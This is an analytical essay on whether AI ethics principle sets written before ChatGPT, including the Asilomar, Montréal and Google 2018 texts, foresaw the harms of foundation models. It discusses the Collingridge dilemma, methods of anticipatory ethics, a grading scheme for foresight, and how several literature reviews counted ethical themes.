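# The track record of ethics principles written before the technologies they targeted

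## The principle sets and the systems they came before

People wrote rules for intelligent machines long before anyone could build one. Isaac Asimov put Three Laws of Robotics into a short story in 1942. British research councils published principles for real robots in 2011, and between 2016 and 2021 companies, governments and professional bodies issued dozens of sets of principles for artificial intelligence. A principle set is a published list of values or duties for a technology, whether it is called laws, principles, guidelines, a charter or a declaration. In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and a kind of AI that few of these texts had described went into use around the world.

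Anyone can now check whether the older lists of principles covered the problems that came later by comparing them with records of AI incidents. Journalists and researchers collect these incidents, which are reported events in which an AI system contributed to harm or near-harm.

### Eighty years of rules

| Date | Principle set or system | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | Three Laws of Robotics | Isaac Asimov, in the story "Runaround" |
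| 2006 | Roboethics Roadmap | EURON, a network of European robotics researchers |
| 2007 | Plan for a robot ethics charter | Government of South Korea |
| 2011 | Five principles of robotics | Two UK research councils, the EPSRC and the AHRC |
| June 2016 | Goals for AI | Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft |
| January 2017 | 23 Asilomar AI Principles | A conference of the Future of Life Institute |
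| 2018 | Company principles | Google, SAP, OpenAI and others |
| February 2019 | *System:* GPT-2 | OpenAI |
| April 2019 | Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI | An expert group of the European Commission |
| June 2020 | *System:* GPT-3 | OpenAI |
| November 2021 | Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | The member states of UNESCO |
| November 2022 | *System:* ChatGPT | OpenAI |

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are language models, which learn from a very large body of text to predict the next word. ChatGPT gave users a chat interface to a later model in the same family.

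Some of the principles came after early versions of the systems they are judged against. The European Commission's experts published their guidelines two months after the release of GPT-2, and UNESCO's members adopted their Recommendation more than a year after the release of GPT-3. So "before" has to mean before wide use, and the useful measure is lead time, the time between the writing of a document and the wide use of the technology it is judged against. If wide use is dated from the release of ChatGPT, Asimov's lead time is eighty years and UNESCO's is twelve months, so it would be odd to expect the same from both.

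Most of the documents come from a short period in the middle of this history. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) searched for every set of ethical principles or guidelines for AI and found 84, 88% of which had appeared after 2016.

### One purpose at a time

The titles on that list give a fair idea of what the drafters were thinking about. A German ethics commission wrote on automated driving, a Council of Europe body on AI in the courts, radiologists' societies on radiology, and a World Economic Forum council on preventing discriminatory outcomes in machine learning. Jobin and colleagues found that the most prominent fears in the research literature and the press were lost jobs, malicious use, systems that escape accountability, and bias. There were exceptions, such as Microsoft's guidelines for developers of conversational AI, but the typical system the drafters considered classified, ranked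 or decided something for one purpose, like detecting a tumour in a scan or choosing which applicants to shortlist. Because somebody had built the system for that job, a committee could ask sensible questions about the job, the users and the people affected.

The drafters' view of AI was common at the time. The philosopher Seth Lazar recalls in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* that as late as mid-2022, people commonly described AI as a patchwork of narrow and brittle skills. A program could beat anyone at chess but fail to adapt if the rules changed slightly. Many thought that real command of language or the visual arts would require artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-like breadth.

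Foundation models arrived instead. These are large models trained on broad data and then used for many tasks, such as the models behind chatbots and image generators. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term. Training is mostly self-supervised, which means that nobody has to label the data. The training procedure hides a word in a sentence, as in the paper's example "I like ___ sprouts", and the model has to supply it. Labelling had been the expensive part, so developers could now train on text at the scale of the web. They then adapt the model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, or just by describing the task in a prompt.

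That definition has lasted. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, uses the same three features (broad data, self-supervision and adaptability). But the definition's boundaries are unclear. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggests that data are "broad" if they cover many economically or strategically useful tasks, which includes a crawl of the web but excludes weather records. A model that only generates music has a far narrower range of uses than a language model. *Frontier AI Regulation* finds none of the definitions it offers fully satisfactory.

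For someone drafting principles, two properties matter more than the definition. Bommasani and colleagues call them emergence and homogenization.

Emergence means that a system's behaviour arises from its training rather than from explicit design. In the machine learning of the 1990s, the way to do a task emerged from examples, but on harder problems experts still had to specify which features of an image or a sentence the program should use. In deep learning, from about 2010, the features emerged too. In foundation models, whole abilities emerge. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. The larger model could take on a new task from a description in its prompt, an ability that its developers had neither specifically trained for nor anticipated. An ethics committee in 2018 had little hope of describing such an ability in advance.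 It may have had a better chance of foreseeing harms such as cheap propaganda, because that does not require knowing how a text generator works.

Homogenization means that many applications depend on the same few models. By 2021 almost all leading language-processing systems were adapted from BERT, a model Google also used in its search engine, or from a handful of others. A flaw in one of these models passes to everything built on it. The company that trains a model, the company that adapts it and the person it hurts may never have heard of one another, which is a problem for a list of duties addressed to "the developer". Bommasani and colleagues repeatedly note that it is easier to reason about a specific system with specific users than about a model that could end up inside any number of systems nobody has thought of yet.

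### Who wrote the lists, and what for

Of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues collected, companies produced 19, government agencies 18, universities and research institutes 9, intergovernmental bodies 8, and non-profits and professional societies 7 each. Twenty came from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom. No African or South American country had issued one of its own.

Twenty-seven documents are written for several groups, and 24 are for the issuer's own people, such as a company's employees. Only three are specifically for developers or designers. Thirteen do not name an audience.

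The principles were written for different reasons, often several within one text. Asimov wanted material for stories, and he got plenty from a ranked list of a robot's duties to protect people, obey them and preserve itself. The British research councils wrote guidance for "designers, builders and users of robots", but they also attached seven messages to the profession, which included some fairly honest public relations. One message was that dealing with obvious public concerns would help everybody make progress, and another was a promise to contact journalists who got robots wrong. The European Parliament's report on robotics recommended civil-law rules to the European Commission, with the aim of preparing legislation. Jobin and colleagues, by contrast, report critics' charge that companies use high-level principles to turn a social problem into a technical one, or to avoid regulation altogether.

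Forecasting was at most a by-product of writing these principles, and a fair assessment has to allow for that. A company that wanted to reassure its customers had no reason to publish a detailed account of how its products might go wrong.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Even an author who wanted to forecast faced a problem that David Collingridge, of Aston University in Britain, described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it, but they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge attributed this to entrenchment, in which other technologies, firms and habits grow up around a technology and depend on it, so that changing it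 means changing all of them.

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, break the argument into assumptions about time, knowledge and power: development has an early and a late phase, its effects become known only in the late phase, and the power to steer it exists in the early phase. They point out that Collingridge never defines "early" and "late" very precisely. They also think the assumption about knowledge is too pessimistic for modern research, where funders and scientists pursue practical purposes from the start. People can assess those purposes long before there are any consequences to measure. This helps more with a cancer-screening tool than with a foundation model, because a foundation model's developers leave most of the purposes to other people.

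Genus and Stirling complain that the many writers who cite Collingridge's dilemma mostly ignore what he proposed next. He wanted decisions that people could easily correct once they turned out to be wrong, rather than better prediction. He therefore recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring technologies that tolerate mistakes, and choosing many small units over a few very large ones that need specialised, expensive infrastructure. By that last standard, building most of an industry's products on a few expensive models is close to the worst arrangement available. By the same reasoning, a principle set can score badly on foresight and still be good policy if it includes a way to notice and fix its errors.

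### Ethics ahead of the technology

Other philosophers were less ready to give up on foresight. James Moor, of Dartmouth College, had earlier written of "policy vacuums", cases where computers let people do things nobody had yet made rules for. In *Why We Need Better Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, published in 2005, he began from the premise that the outcome of technological development is not inevitable, because people collectively choose which technologies to have and how to use them. On his account, a technological revolution goes through stages of introduction, permeation and power, and the ethical problems multiply as its social impact grows. Ethicists at the time mostly worked on technologies already in everyday use. Moor wanted them to start at the first stage and continue through the others, to work alongside scientists and engineers, and to offer more than standard moral theories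 applied to a new technology. He had in mind coming revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and neurotechnology.

In *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (2012), Brey, a philosopher at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, agreed with Moor and thought that far too little work had gone into methods for identifying a technology's ethical problems before it is in wide use. Such work is usually called anticipatory ethics, and the paper sets out Brey's own version of it.

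He begins with a choice. The cautious course is to discuss only what will be true of a technology however it develops. Anyone could tell early on that nuclear power would leave radioactive waste. This is reliable, but it misses every problem that depends on a particular product or use. The bolder course is to forecast products and uses and then examine those, at the risk of spending years on things that never arrive. Brey takes the bolder course and gives it some structure by dividing the analysis into levels:

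- The technology itself, for instance the set of techniques for splitting and fusing atomic nuclei. Engineers are the people to ask about this.
- The artifacts people make with it, such as reactors and bombs.
- The applications, meaning particular uses by particular people in particular places. A drug that is safe for most patients may harm one group of them, or a doctor may use it to end a life.

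For artifacts and applications, Brey would have ethicists read existing forecasts, survey experts and hold round tables with them. Even science fiction can supply ideas, as long as someone checks that they are feasible. The ethicists then examine the projected products and uses for harms, rights violations and unjust distributions. Brey concedes that any such forecast will overlook likely products and include some that never appear.

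Floridi and Strait (2020), in *Ethical Foresight Analysis*, review six methods of ethical foresight. One is the Delphi method, in which a facilitator questions experts anonymously in repeated rounds until their answers converge. Another is a continuing dialogue with developers, based on a checklist of nine ethical concerns. A third uses scenarios in which morality changes along with the technology, because people who grow up with smartphones may understand "privacy" differently from their parents. Several of the six, including Brey's, were published before the wave of AI principles began, so drafters who wanted a method could have used one.

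It is less clear whether foresight would have helped them much. Floridi and Strait found that these methods demand time and openness, which companies racing to launch a product are reluctant to give. Methods that rely on past controversies can miss new kinds of concern. Foresight also tends to fail when it is done only once, because circumstances change and the analysis becomes outdated, and a list of principles that is published and never revised has the same weakness. They also report a finding by the researcher Katie Shilton, who tried Brey's approach with design teams. It worked less well on infrastructure than on products that people use directly, because engineers struggled to picture infrastructure in a social setting. The same difficulty would apply to foundation models, which are infrastructure in this sense.

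David Sanford Horner professes a "radical scepticism" that anyone can fill Moor's policy vacuums by anticipating them. He argues that information about the future is imperfect, that technology develops in jumps, and that technologies can have effects opposite to the intended ones. He also cites the Oedipus effect, where a prediction changes what people do and so changes whether it comes true.

Lazar grants much of this in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*. He thinks some people were too quick to predict that synthetic content would destroy democratic institutions by itself. He argues that ethicists should stay within a "technological horizon", the futures that one can reasonably understand from present systems and institutions. Within it, they should identify features of a technology that make some harm more likely, without claiming to know how everything will turn out. As an example of the Oedipus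 effect doing good, he says that discrimination by machine-learning systems has so far been less severe than the literature might have led one to fear, and he credits the researchers who warned of it early and worked out remedies. He asserts this more than he demonstrates it, but if he is even partly right, some of the best warnings will have been followed by the fewest incidents.

### What is at stake for today's drafters

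People writing principles now are in roughly the same position as those who drafted them in 2018, but with less time. Lazar's example is the language-model agent, a system that carries out complex tasks without direct human supervision. Unreliability might stall these agents for years, or they might match a competent person at a computer, or far surpass one. Drafters have to write the rules without knowing which will happen. A company can also release a new model to billions of people with a software update, which shortens the period in which, by Collingridge's reasoning, people know enough to act and can still do so easily.

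So it matters how the earlier lists went wrong, if they did. If their drafters named the right values but did not foresee how the harms would come about, today's drafters should focus on mechanisms and talk to engineers more than to other committees. If the earlier drafters described the harms quite well and the harms happened anyway, the problem was not a lack of foresight, and the effort should go into enforcement. If nobody could have described the harms, today's drafters should write a short document with a date for its revision.

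## Reading a principle as a prediction

A principle tells people what ought to happen, so no event can make it false. A driver who does 50 in a 30 zone breaks the speed limit without refuting it. But the council that put up the sign believed that cars can go faster than 30 on that road, that drivers choose their speed, that fast cars hurt people there, and that a driver who sees the sign can slow down. Anyone can check these beliefs, and a council that put the same sign on a footpath would be wrong about them.

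Rules for AI rest on beliefs of the same sort. A duty presupposes a hazard, an agent who causes it, someone who suffers from it and a remedy within somebody's power. Citizens, experts and officials in Canada worked out the *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) together. Under one of its clauses, developers must avoid creating "dependencies" by capturing people's attention, or by imitating human features such as a voice in ways that could make people confuse the system with a human. All four presuppositions are open to checking:

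- The hazard is that people come to depend on AI systems. Later reports can show whether they did.
- The agent is the developer who gives the system its voice. The drafters would have picked the wrong agent if users mostly brought the dependence about themselves, say by inventing a character for the system to play.
- The person harmed is presumably the user, although the drafters did not specify anyone.
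- The remedy is to leave the imitation out. This works only if the imitation causes the dependence, and only if a developer can remove it from a system that learned to write from human text.

Sometimes a principle's underlying assumption fails completely. The Montréal Declaration also says that people should be able to verify at all times that AI systems do "what they were programed for", and that it is unreasonable to blame developers or users when a reliable system does harm while being used "as intended". Both clauses assume a system with a set purpose, such as a tumour detector. A foundation model often has no set purpose, and then there is nothing to check its behaviour or use against.

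Principle sets also contain some plain statements of fact. The preamble to the *Montréal Declaration* states that intelligent machines "can" disrupt the job market and influence politics, among other things. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) state that advanced AI "could" bring a profound change in the history of life on Earth. Statements this cautious are hard to get wrong. The Asilomar list also advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, and that advice has aged well.

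### Four grades of foresight

Each foresight grade rates one document on one problem. The document gets 0 if nothing in it bears on the problem, 1 if it names only a relevant value, 2 if it names the kind of harm, and 3 if it names how the harm would come about. If several clauses bear on the same problem, the best one sets the grade. A separate mark records whether the document contains a usable duty, which is one that requires an identifiable party to do or avoid something and whose compliance an outsider could check.

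Emotional dependence on chatbots is a convenient test case for reading principles as predictions, because the Asilomar list, the Montréal text and the AI principles that Google published in June 2018 differ so much in how far they address it.

| Text | Relevant wording | Grade | Usable duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | None | 0 | No |
| Future of Life Institute, 2017, on human values | "human dignity, rights, freedoms, and cultural diversity" | 1 | No |
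| *Montréal Declaration*, on solidarity | AI must not threaten "moral and emotional human relationships" | 2 | No |
| *Montréal Declaration*, on autonomy | "dependencies" through capturing attention or imitating humans | 3 | Yes |

The Asilomar text barely earns a 1, on the grounds that dependence can compromise a person's freedom. The Montréal text earns a 3 overall because of its clause on autonomy. A 3 means that the drafters specified how the system would lead to the harm, so later evidence can support or undermine their claim. The Montréal drafters may have been only half right about the mechanism. They tied the danger of imitation to confusion between machines and humans, but a person can grow attached to a chatbot while knowing that it is a machine.

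Each document gets a separate grade for each topic. Google's principles get a 0 on dependence. They get a 3 on discrimination because they warn that "algorithms and datasets" can reflect and reinforce unfair biases, and datasets are one source of that bias. The Montréal Declaration gets a 2 on discrimination because it says developers must design and train systems so as not to "create, reinforce, or reproduce discrimination", which names the harm but only hints at its source.

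Ethics principles often contain a forecast or a usable duty, but not both. The Future of Life Institute's principle that "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided" names a hazard but doesn't specify whether governments, generals or manufacturers should act. Google's pledge not to build weapons sets a clear duty but contains hardly any forecast. In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) single out industry commitments against autonomous weapons as the kind of principle that people can use to hold a company to account, though they add that such a principle matters to only one sector and has many dissenters. The Montréal text also has a clause under which users should easily be able to tell whether they are talking to a chatbot or a person, which anyone can check by opening the service.

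Some clauses are hard to grade. The Montréal Declaration says that AI must not be "developed to spread untrustworthy information, lies, or propaganda", and that its designers should try to contain the spread of such material. As a prediction of deliberate propaganda, the clause earns a clear 2. It is much harder to grade as a prediction of chatbots that confidently state made-up facts, which no developer intended. On a generous reading, "untrustworthy information" describes this output exactly. But the first half of the clause concerns systems built to mislead, and its remedy of not building them does not help an honest company whose chatbot invents facts. The second half applies whatever the developer intended, which keeps the case open. A 1 seems fairer than a 2, because a developer who read the clause in 2018 would have looked for propagandists.

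The Asilomar principle on privacy raises the same difficulty. It would give people control over "the data they generate", which most readers in 2017 probably took to mean records of clicks, purchases and movements. Read literally, the phrase also covers the essays and drawings that people put on the web and companies later used to train models. The drafters may have meant to include these, but only a reader who knows about the later dispute is likely to interpret the phrase that way.

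### "AI should be fair"

The principle that AI should be fair is too vague for any lending record to contradict it. If a bank's program turns down more applicants from one group than from another, a critic can call the result unfair because the outcomes differ, and the bank can call it fair because the program applied the same standard to everyone. A rough test for this vagueness is to ask which harms a clause doesn't cover. "Human dignity" covers almost all of them, so finding it in a document is poor evidence that the drafters had any particular harm in mind.

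Complaints that principles are vague are usually about guidance more than prediction. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argues that commitments to fairness or dignity are too unspecific to guide action. He calls fairness and dignity "essentially contested concepts" because reasonable people disagree about what they mean. The disagreement emerges only when someone tries to build something, and developers then have to settle it as they see fit.

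Mittelstadt contrasts this with medicine, whose ethics also starts from a few broad principles. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health, and they have a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and boards that can take away a licence. They also have past disasters to learn from. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study in the United States. If detail in ethics mostly comes from looking back at failures, AI principles written before the failures were likely to be vague.

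Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, calls AI ethics principles "meaningless". One of his examples is the Montréal principle that AI must promote the well-being of all sentient beings. AI may help people communicate and trade while its energy use damages the climate other animals depend on, and the principle does not settle whose well-being counts for more. He thinks "sustainability" is even emptier, because the oil and gas industry also promotes its use of AI as sustainable.

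The Montréal drafters described their principles as points on a "moral compass" and wrote that nobody may interpret them "in just any way", because the interpretation has to be coherent. But a company can still read every principle coherently and in its own favour. Whittlestone and colleagues suspect that the vagueness makes agreement possible, and that nearly everyone can endorse AI for "the benefit of humanity" because the phrase carries "few if any real commitments".

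Defenders of guidelines reply that the critics have picked the weakest examples. Some guidelines list detailed requirements under their broad values, and one set has seven principles and more than 70 requirements. A requirement also only has to be clear enough for a non-ethicist to tell whether a developer has met it, and it doesn't have to contain an engineering solution.

The defenders also argue that a broad value is sometimes the right thing to write, and fairness is their best example. Suppose that 30% of borrowers from one group will default, and 10% from another. A bank might want its program to flag the same share of both groups as risky. It might also want flagged borrowers to have the same default rate in both groups, and unflagged borrowers to have the same default rate in both groups. The bank cannot have both, because a group's overall default rate is *fp* + (1 − *f*)*q*, where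 *f* is the share of the group that the program flags, *p* is the default rate among the people it flags and *q* is the default rate among the rest. If *f*, *p* and *q* were the same in both groups, the overall rates would be equal too, but they are 30% and 10%. A drafter who wrote one of these measures into a principle for all AI would be giving somebody bad advice. It may be better to name the value and require developers to choose a measure, explain the choice and publish it.

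This answers Munn well on fairness, but less well on "sustainability", where nobody has shown that precision is impossible. *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* also defends high-level principles, but concedes that people find them hard to translate into practice through explicit rules.

The dispute has limited bearing on the question of foresight. A rule that developers must choose and publish a fairness measure is definite enough to follow, but it doesn't identify what will go wrong. The Montréal clause on human relationships is far too vague for an engineer to follow, yet it shows that in 2018 somebody was worried about what machines might do to friendships.

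### The objection that principles are not forecasts

Someone who tells a friend not to drink and drive isn't predicting that the friend will. If the friend takes a taxi, the advice has worked, and it would be wrong to fault it because no crash occurred. Drafters of principles can make the same defence, since few of them try to describe the future. Some scholars of emerging technology reject even the goal of prediction. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* treats anticipation as a capacity, spread through society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". By that standard, the best part of the Montréal text might be the passage where its drafters call it an open document and ask for revisions.

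The objection is weaker when the drafters themselves asked for foresight. The *Montréal Declaration* tells everyone involved in AI development to anticipate the harmful consequences of its use "as far as possible", and says politicians should anticipate serious risks. It is therefore fair to ask how well its own drafters anticipated such problems.

The more general reply draws on Lazar's view that ethicists should name features of a technology that make a harm more likely, and leave the overall outcome open. He argues that because large platform companies dominate the digital economy, language-model agents that act on people's behalf will tend to concentrate power further. He presents this as a hazard that people can act against and as one force among many, and he does not conclude that the platforms will win.

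On this view, a principle combines a duty with a conditional claim that if systems with feature *F* enter setting *S*, harm *H* becomes more likely. In terms of probabilities, P(*H* | *F*, *S*) is greater than P(*H* | not *F*, *S*). If everyone obeys the principle and the harm never occurs, that does not refute the claim, just as a friend who takes a taxi home after drinking does not refute the claim that drunk driving makes crashes more likely.

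Claims like this can also fail. The Montréal drafters worried that AI would confine people to a "filtering bubble", in which recommendation software shows them only what suits their profile. Lazar uses the filter bubble as an example of a premature prediction. Early proponents of the idea saw that the technology could trap people and concluded that it would, but he thinks the reality has proved much more complicated. He says the same of fears about finely targeted advertising, which research has found to have modest effects, if any.

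Even with Lazar's reply, conditional claims are hard to test. Testing one requires comparing cases with the feature and cases without it, and collections of incident reports are not built for that. A hundred reports of people who became dependent on chatbots with human voices do not show that the voice was responsible, because chatbots without a voice might produce just as many cases per user. Almost no count of incidents could refute a claim that something becomes "more likely", with no number attached. A high count seems to confirm it, and its defenders can attribute a low one to luck or to people heeding the warning, as Lazar himself does with discriminatory algorithms.

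Nordmann (2007) complained in *If and Then* that writers on the ethics of nanotechnology would open a sentence with an "if" about a remote possibility and treat it as inevitable by the end. In his example, an argument starts by saying that if people could ever stop ageing, withholding the treatment might be like murder, and ends by treating anyone who doubts that the research will succeed as complicit in murder. He contrasted this with the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if current warming continues, which made people ask whether the trend would continue and whether they could stop it. He worried that imaginary futures use up scarce ethical attention. *Speculating about technology in ethics*, an apparently anonymous post on an Oxford practical-ethics blog, adds that the less anyone knows about a technology, the more its ethicists have to speculate.

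Lazar guards against this with his technological horizon. Most drafters of principles stated no condition. They wrote about "AI systems", a term that covers both a spam filter and a machine more intelligent than any human. The Future of Life Institute did state a condition in one case, asking for strict controls on systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth. Where the condition is missing, readers have to guess which systems the drafters had in mind, and it is easy to guess in the drafters' favour once the technology has arrived.

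A theory of conditional hazards also doesn't settle how to judge omissions. Google made no claim about emotional dependence in 2018, so it made no false one. A score of 0 means the document left a topic out, and whether that is a fault depends on how complete the document was meant to be.

### Foresight, advice and compliance

Arguments about whether AI principles "worked" often conflate whether the drafters foresaw the problem, whether their advice was good, and whether anyone followed it. Munn moves quickly between these questions. His charge that principles are meaningless concerns their content. He also calls them "isolated", because the industry and its university courses neglect ethics, and "toothless", because breaking them carries no penalty. Those last two charges could both be true even if the drafters had foreseen every problem.

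Mittelstadt's best evidence is about compliance, so it doesn't show whether the people who wrote the codes foresaw the right problems. He cites an experiment in which McNamara and colleagues told software developers and students to consider the ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. Their decisions did not differ discernibly from those of a control group. He also cites interviews that Vakkuri and colleagues held at five companies involved in AI development. Everyone they interviewed thought ethics important but said their development work did not take it into account. Mittelstadt also reports a meta-analysis of codes of conduct in general, which found that merely having a code has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but that a code does have an effect when an organisation builds it into its culture and enforces it. O'Hara (2026) still makes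 the underlying complaint in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics*, pointing out that there is no legal demand to be ethical.

Good foresight can also produce doubtful advice. A committee of the British House of Lords foresaw that decisions nobody could explain would harm people, and concluded that no one should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless the system can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Whittlestone and colleagues object that some programs diagnose certain conditions more accurately than doctors but cannot necessarily give a full explanation. Patients might reasonably prefer the more accurate diagnosis. The committee would get credit for identifying the problem even though following its advice could lead to deaths.

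Advice can also be sound without much foresight. The Montréal Declaration says developers should test AI systems for reliability and security before putting them on the market, and report errors and unexpected effects to the authorities and the people affected. Developers can follow this advice without knowing which errors to expect. It resembles Collingridge's recommendation to make decisions that are easy to correct.

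Compliance is the hardest of the three to judge from outside. Google described its principles as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development", a claim about its own conduct that somebody with access to the company could test. If a product then harms a user in the way a principle described, the incident supports the drafters' view of the hazard, but it does not show whether the company ignored the principle or followed it and found that it did not help. Determining that requires knowing what the company did before the product went on sale, which news stories about the harm often leave out.

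## Selecting and coding the guidelines

Ethics principles from 2018 look far-sighted if judged by the Montréal clause on dependence, but careless if judged by Google's list, which doesn't mention the subject. Anyone who searches enough old documents will find a sentence that fits today's news, and may then treat the document it came from as typical. To test foresight fairly, researchers have to choose the documents before checking what is in them.

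### Choosing without hindsight

A fixed cut-off date excludes texts written after the problems had started. Jobin and colleagues stopped collecting on 23 April 2019, about two months after the release of GPT-2 and three and a half years before ChatGPT. The largest collection, in *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), runs from 2014 to 2022, according to Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI*. Some of its later drafters could have tried GPT-3 before writing.

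Dates are less reliable than they seem, because organisations revise their principles and companies can change a web page without telling anyone. Jobin and colleagues date Microsoft's principles to 2017, while Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, dates them to 2019. He also dates the European Commission experts' guidelines to 2018, when the experts released a draft, but Jobin and colleagues use 2019, the year of the final text. GPT-2 came out between the draft and the final text. So a researcher needs the original version, or at least an archived copy from a known day.

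Revisions to guidelines can be large. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, published a draft of its *Ethically Aligned Design* in 2016 and a first edition in 2019 that was more than twice as long. Hagendorff's table lists human autonomy as a theme of the 2019 edition but not of the draft. The IEEE should therefore get credit for that theme from 2019, although the title dates from 2016.

Researchers should also write down their inclusion rules before they start, so that they can't invent a reason to drop a document that spoils the result. Jobin and colleagues did this and piloted their procedure before collecting any documents. A document had to be in one of five languages, come from an institution, refer to AI or a related concept in its title or description, and express a moral preference for some course of action. Existing online collections gave them 27 documents. Google searches,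 run with the browser history wiped, added 28, and citations in those documents led to another 17. They found the last 12 by watching for new publications until the cut-off.

Hagendorff's rules were looser. He excluded documents more than five years old, documents about a single country and most company policies. But he kept the European, American and Chinese texts because they came from the three AI "superpowers", and he kept the lists from Google, Microsoft, IBM and DeepMind because media coverage had made them well known. Each exception is reasonable, but together they make it unlikely that another researcher would arrive at the same 21 documents. Hagendorff called the study a "comprehensive evaluation" in the preprint, but used the more modest "semi-systematic" in the journal version, Hagendorff (2020), which also has a 22nd document.

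Fjeld and colleagues chose 36 prominent documents. According to Corrêa and colleagues, Fjeld's team kept the number small partly so that a chart could show every document side by side. Corrêa and colleagues instead merged two public inventories of 167 and 90 documents, removed the duplicates and searched the web for more, including texts on robots, data and software.

| Compilers | Documents | Basis of selection | Left out |
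|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | Written protocol and a wide search | Texts without a moral stance |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | Prominence, with a spread of regions and issuers | Purely descriptive texts, and texts on one application |
| Hagendorff | 21, later 22 | Relevance to international debate | Robot texts, and most national and company texts |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | Two inventories and further searches | Texts in languages the team couldn't read |

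The older samples have an advantage for judging foresight because Jobin, Fjeld and Hagendorff all closed their lists before ChatGPT existed. Hagendorff may have favoured famous documents, but he could not have favoured documents because they looked wise after ChatGPT's release. Anyone who draws up a new sample today has to work hard to avoid that hindsight bias.

Selecting guidelines by fame is still a problem for other reasons. Héder (2020), in *A criticism of AI ethics guidelines*, picked seven documents by their likely influence and admitted that influence is hard to judge precisely. That method suits his purpose, which was to ask what a rational guideline would look like. It would be a poor way to find out what drafters in general foresaw, because influential issuers may have had more money, more lawyers or more to lose.

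### How four teams counted the same themes

The teams disagree a good deal about how often drafters raised even the most familiar themes.

| Theme | Jobin and colleagues (84) | Fjeld and colleagues (36) | Hagendorff's preprint (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 56% | 97% | 81% |
| Fairness or justice | 81% | 100% | 81% |
| Transparency | 87% | 94% | 71% |
| Accountability or responsibility | 71% | 97% | 81% |
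| Solidarity | 7% | not a separate theme | 48% |

Some of this comes from how the samples were chosen. Jobin and colleagues included documents on narrow subjects, such as a Finnish ministry's report on work, whose drafters had less reason to mention privacy. Hagendorff looked for texts that tried to cover the whole field. The statement that almost all drafters foresaw privacy problems describes Fjeld's sample fairly but not Jobin's.

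Most of the remaining difference comes from how each review defined its themes. Jobin and colleagues count explainability as part of transparency, while Hagendorff gives it a separate row. Three of his documents are marked for explainability but not for transparency. Merging the two rows raises his transparency count from 15 documents to 18, or 86%, almost exactly what Jobin and colleagues found. Hagendorff's solidarity category is the broader one because it covers "inclusion", which Jobin and colleagues put under justice. Solidarity is therefore fairly common in his review but marginal in theirs.

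The reviews disagree most about how many guidelines mention sustainability. Jobin and colleagues found it in 14 of 84 documents, or 17%. Hagendorff marks 71% of his documents as covering "common good, sustainability, well-being". Corrêa and colleagues report that only 4% of Hagendorff's documents mention sustainability, a figure that seems to come from his row on the hidden costs of AI.

Two guidelines can also give opposite advice and still be counted under the same principle. Corrêa and colleagues take an example about privacy from Fjeld's study. They read a 2018 Chinese white paper as allowing for AI to gather information beyond what people have consented to, and an Indian discussion paper as calling for the public to learn enough to give real consent.

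The rare themes are more interesting than the common ones for judging foresight about generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio, video or code. Corrêa and colleagues identified 17 principles in their 200 documents. Very few of the documents valued truthfulness, intellectual property or children's rights, according to Nanowerk's *Researchers measure global consensus over the ethical use of AI*, which is striking for a collection that runs to 2022. But this result only covers the values that drafters named, and a drafter who wrote about "misinformation" might have foreseen the problem without using the word "truthfulness".

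### Hagendorff's table

Hagendorff's study is the most useful of the four for this purpose because it includes a table of the themes he marked for each document, so anyone can look up his coding and dispute it.

He gave a mark only where the drafters explicitly discussed a theme in one or more paragraphs. An isolated mention did not count, unless the whole document was so short that it consisted of nothing but brief mentions. These are most of his 22 themes, with the counts from both versions:

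| Theme | Preprint (of 21) | Published (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 17 | 18 |
| Fairness, non-discrimination, justice | 17 | 18 |
| Accountability | 17 | 17 |
| Transparency, openness | 15 | 16 |
| Safety, cybersecurity | 15 | 16 |
| Common good, sustainability, well-being | 15 | 16 |
| Human oversight, control, auditing | 12 | 12 |
| Explainability | 10 | 10 |
| Solidarity, inclusion, social cohesion | 10 | 11 |
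| Future of employment | 8 | 9 |
| Military uses, dual use, arms race | 7 | 8 |
| Human autonomy | 7 | 7 |
| Diversity in the field of AI | 6 | 7 |
| Protection of whistleblowers | 2 | 3 |
| Hidden labour and resource costs | 1 | 2 |

The extra document in the published version is the 2019 report of the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation. Adding it doubled the count for hidden costs. In a sample this small, one extra document can make an isolated concern look like one shared by a few organisations. The documents are also not independent. AI Now wrote four of the 22 and the IEEE wrote two, so the counts partly reflect how often the same organisations published.

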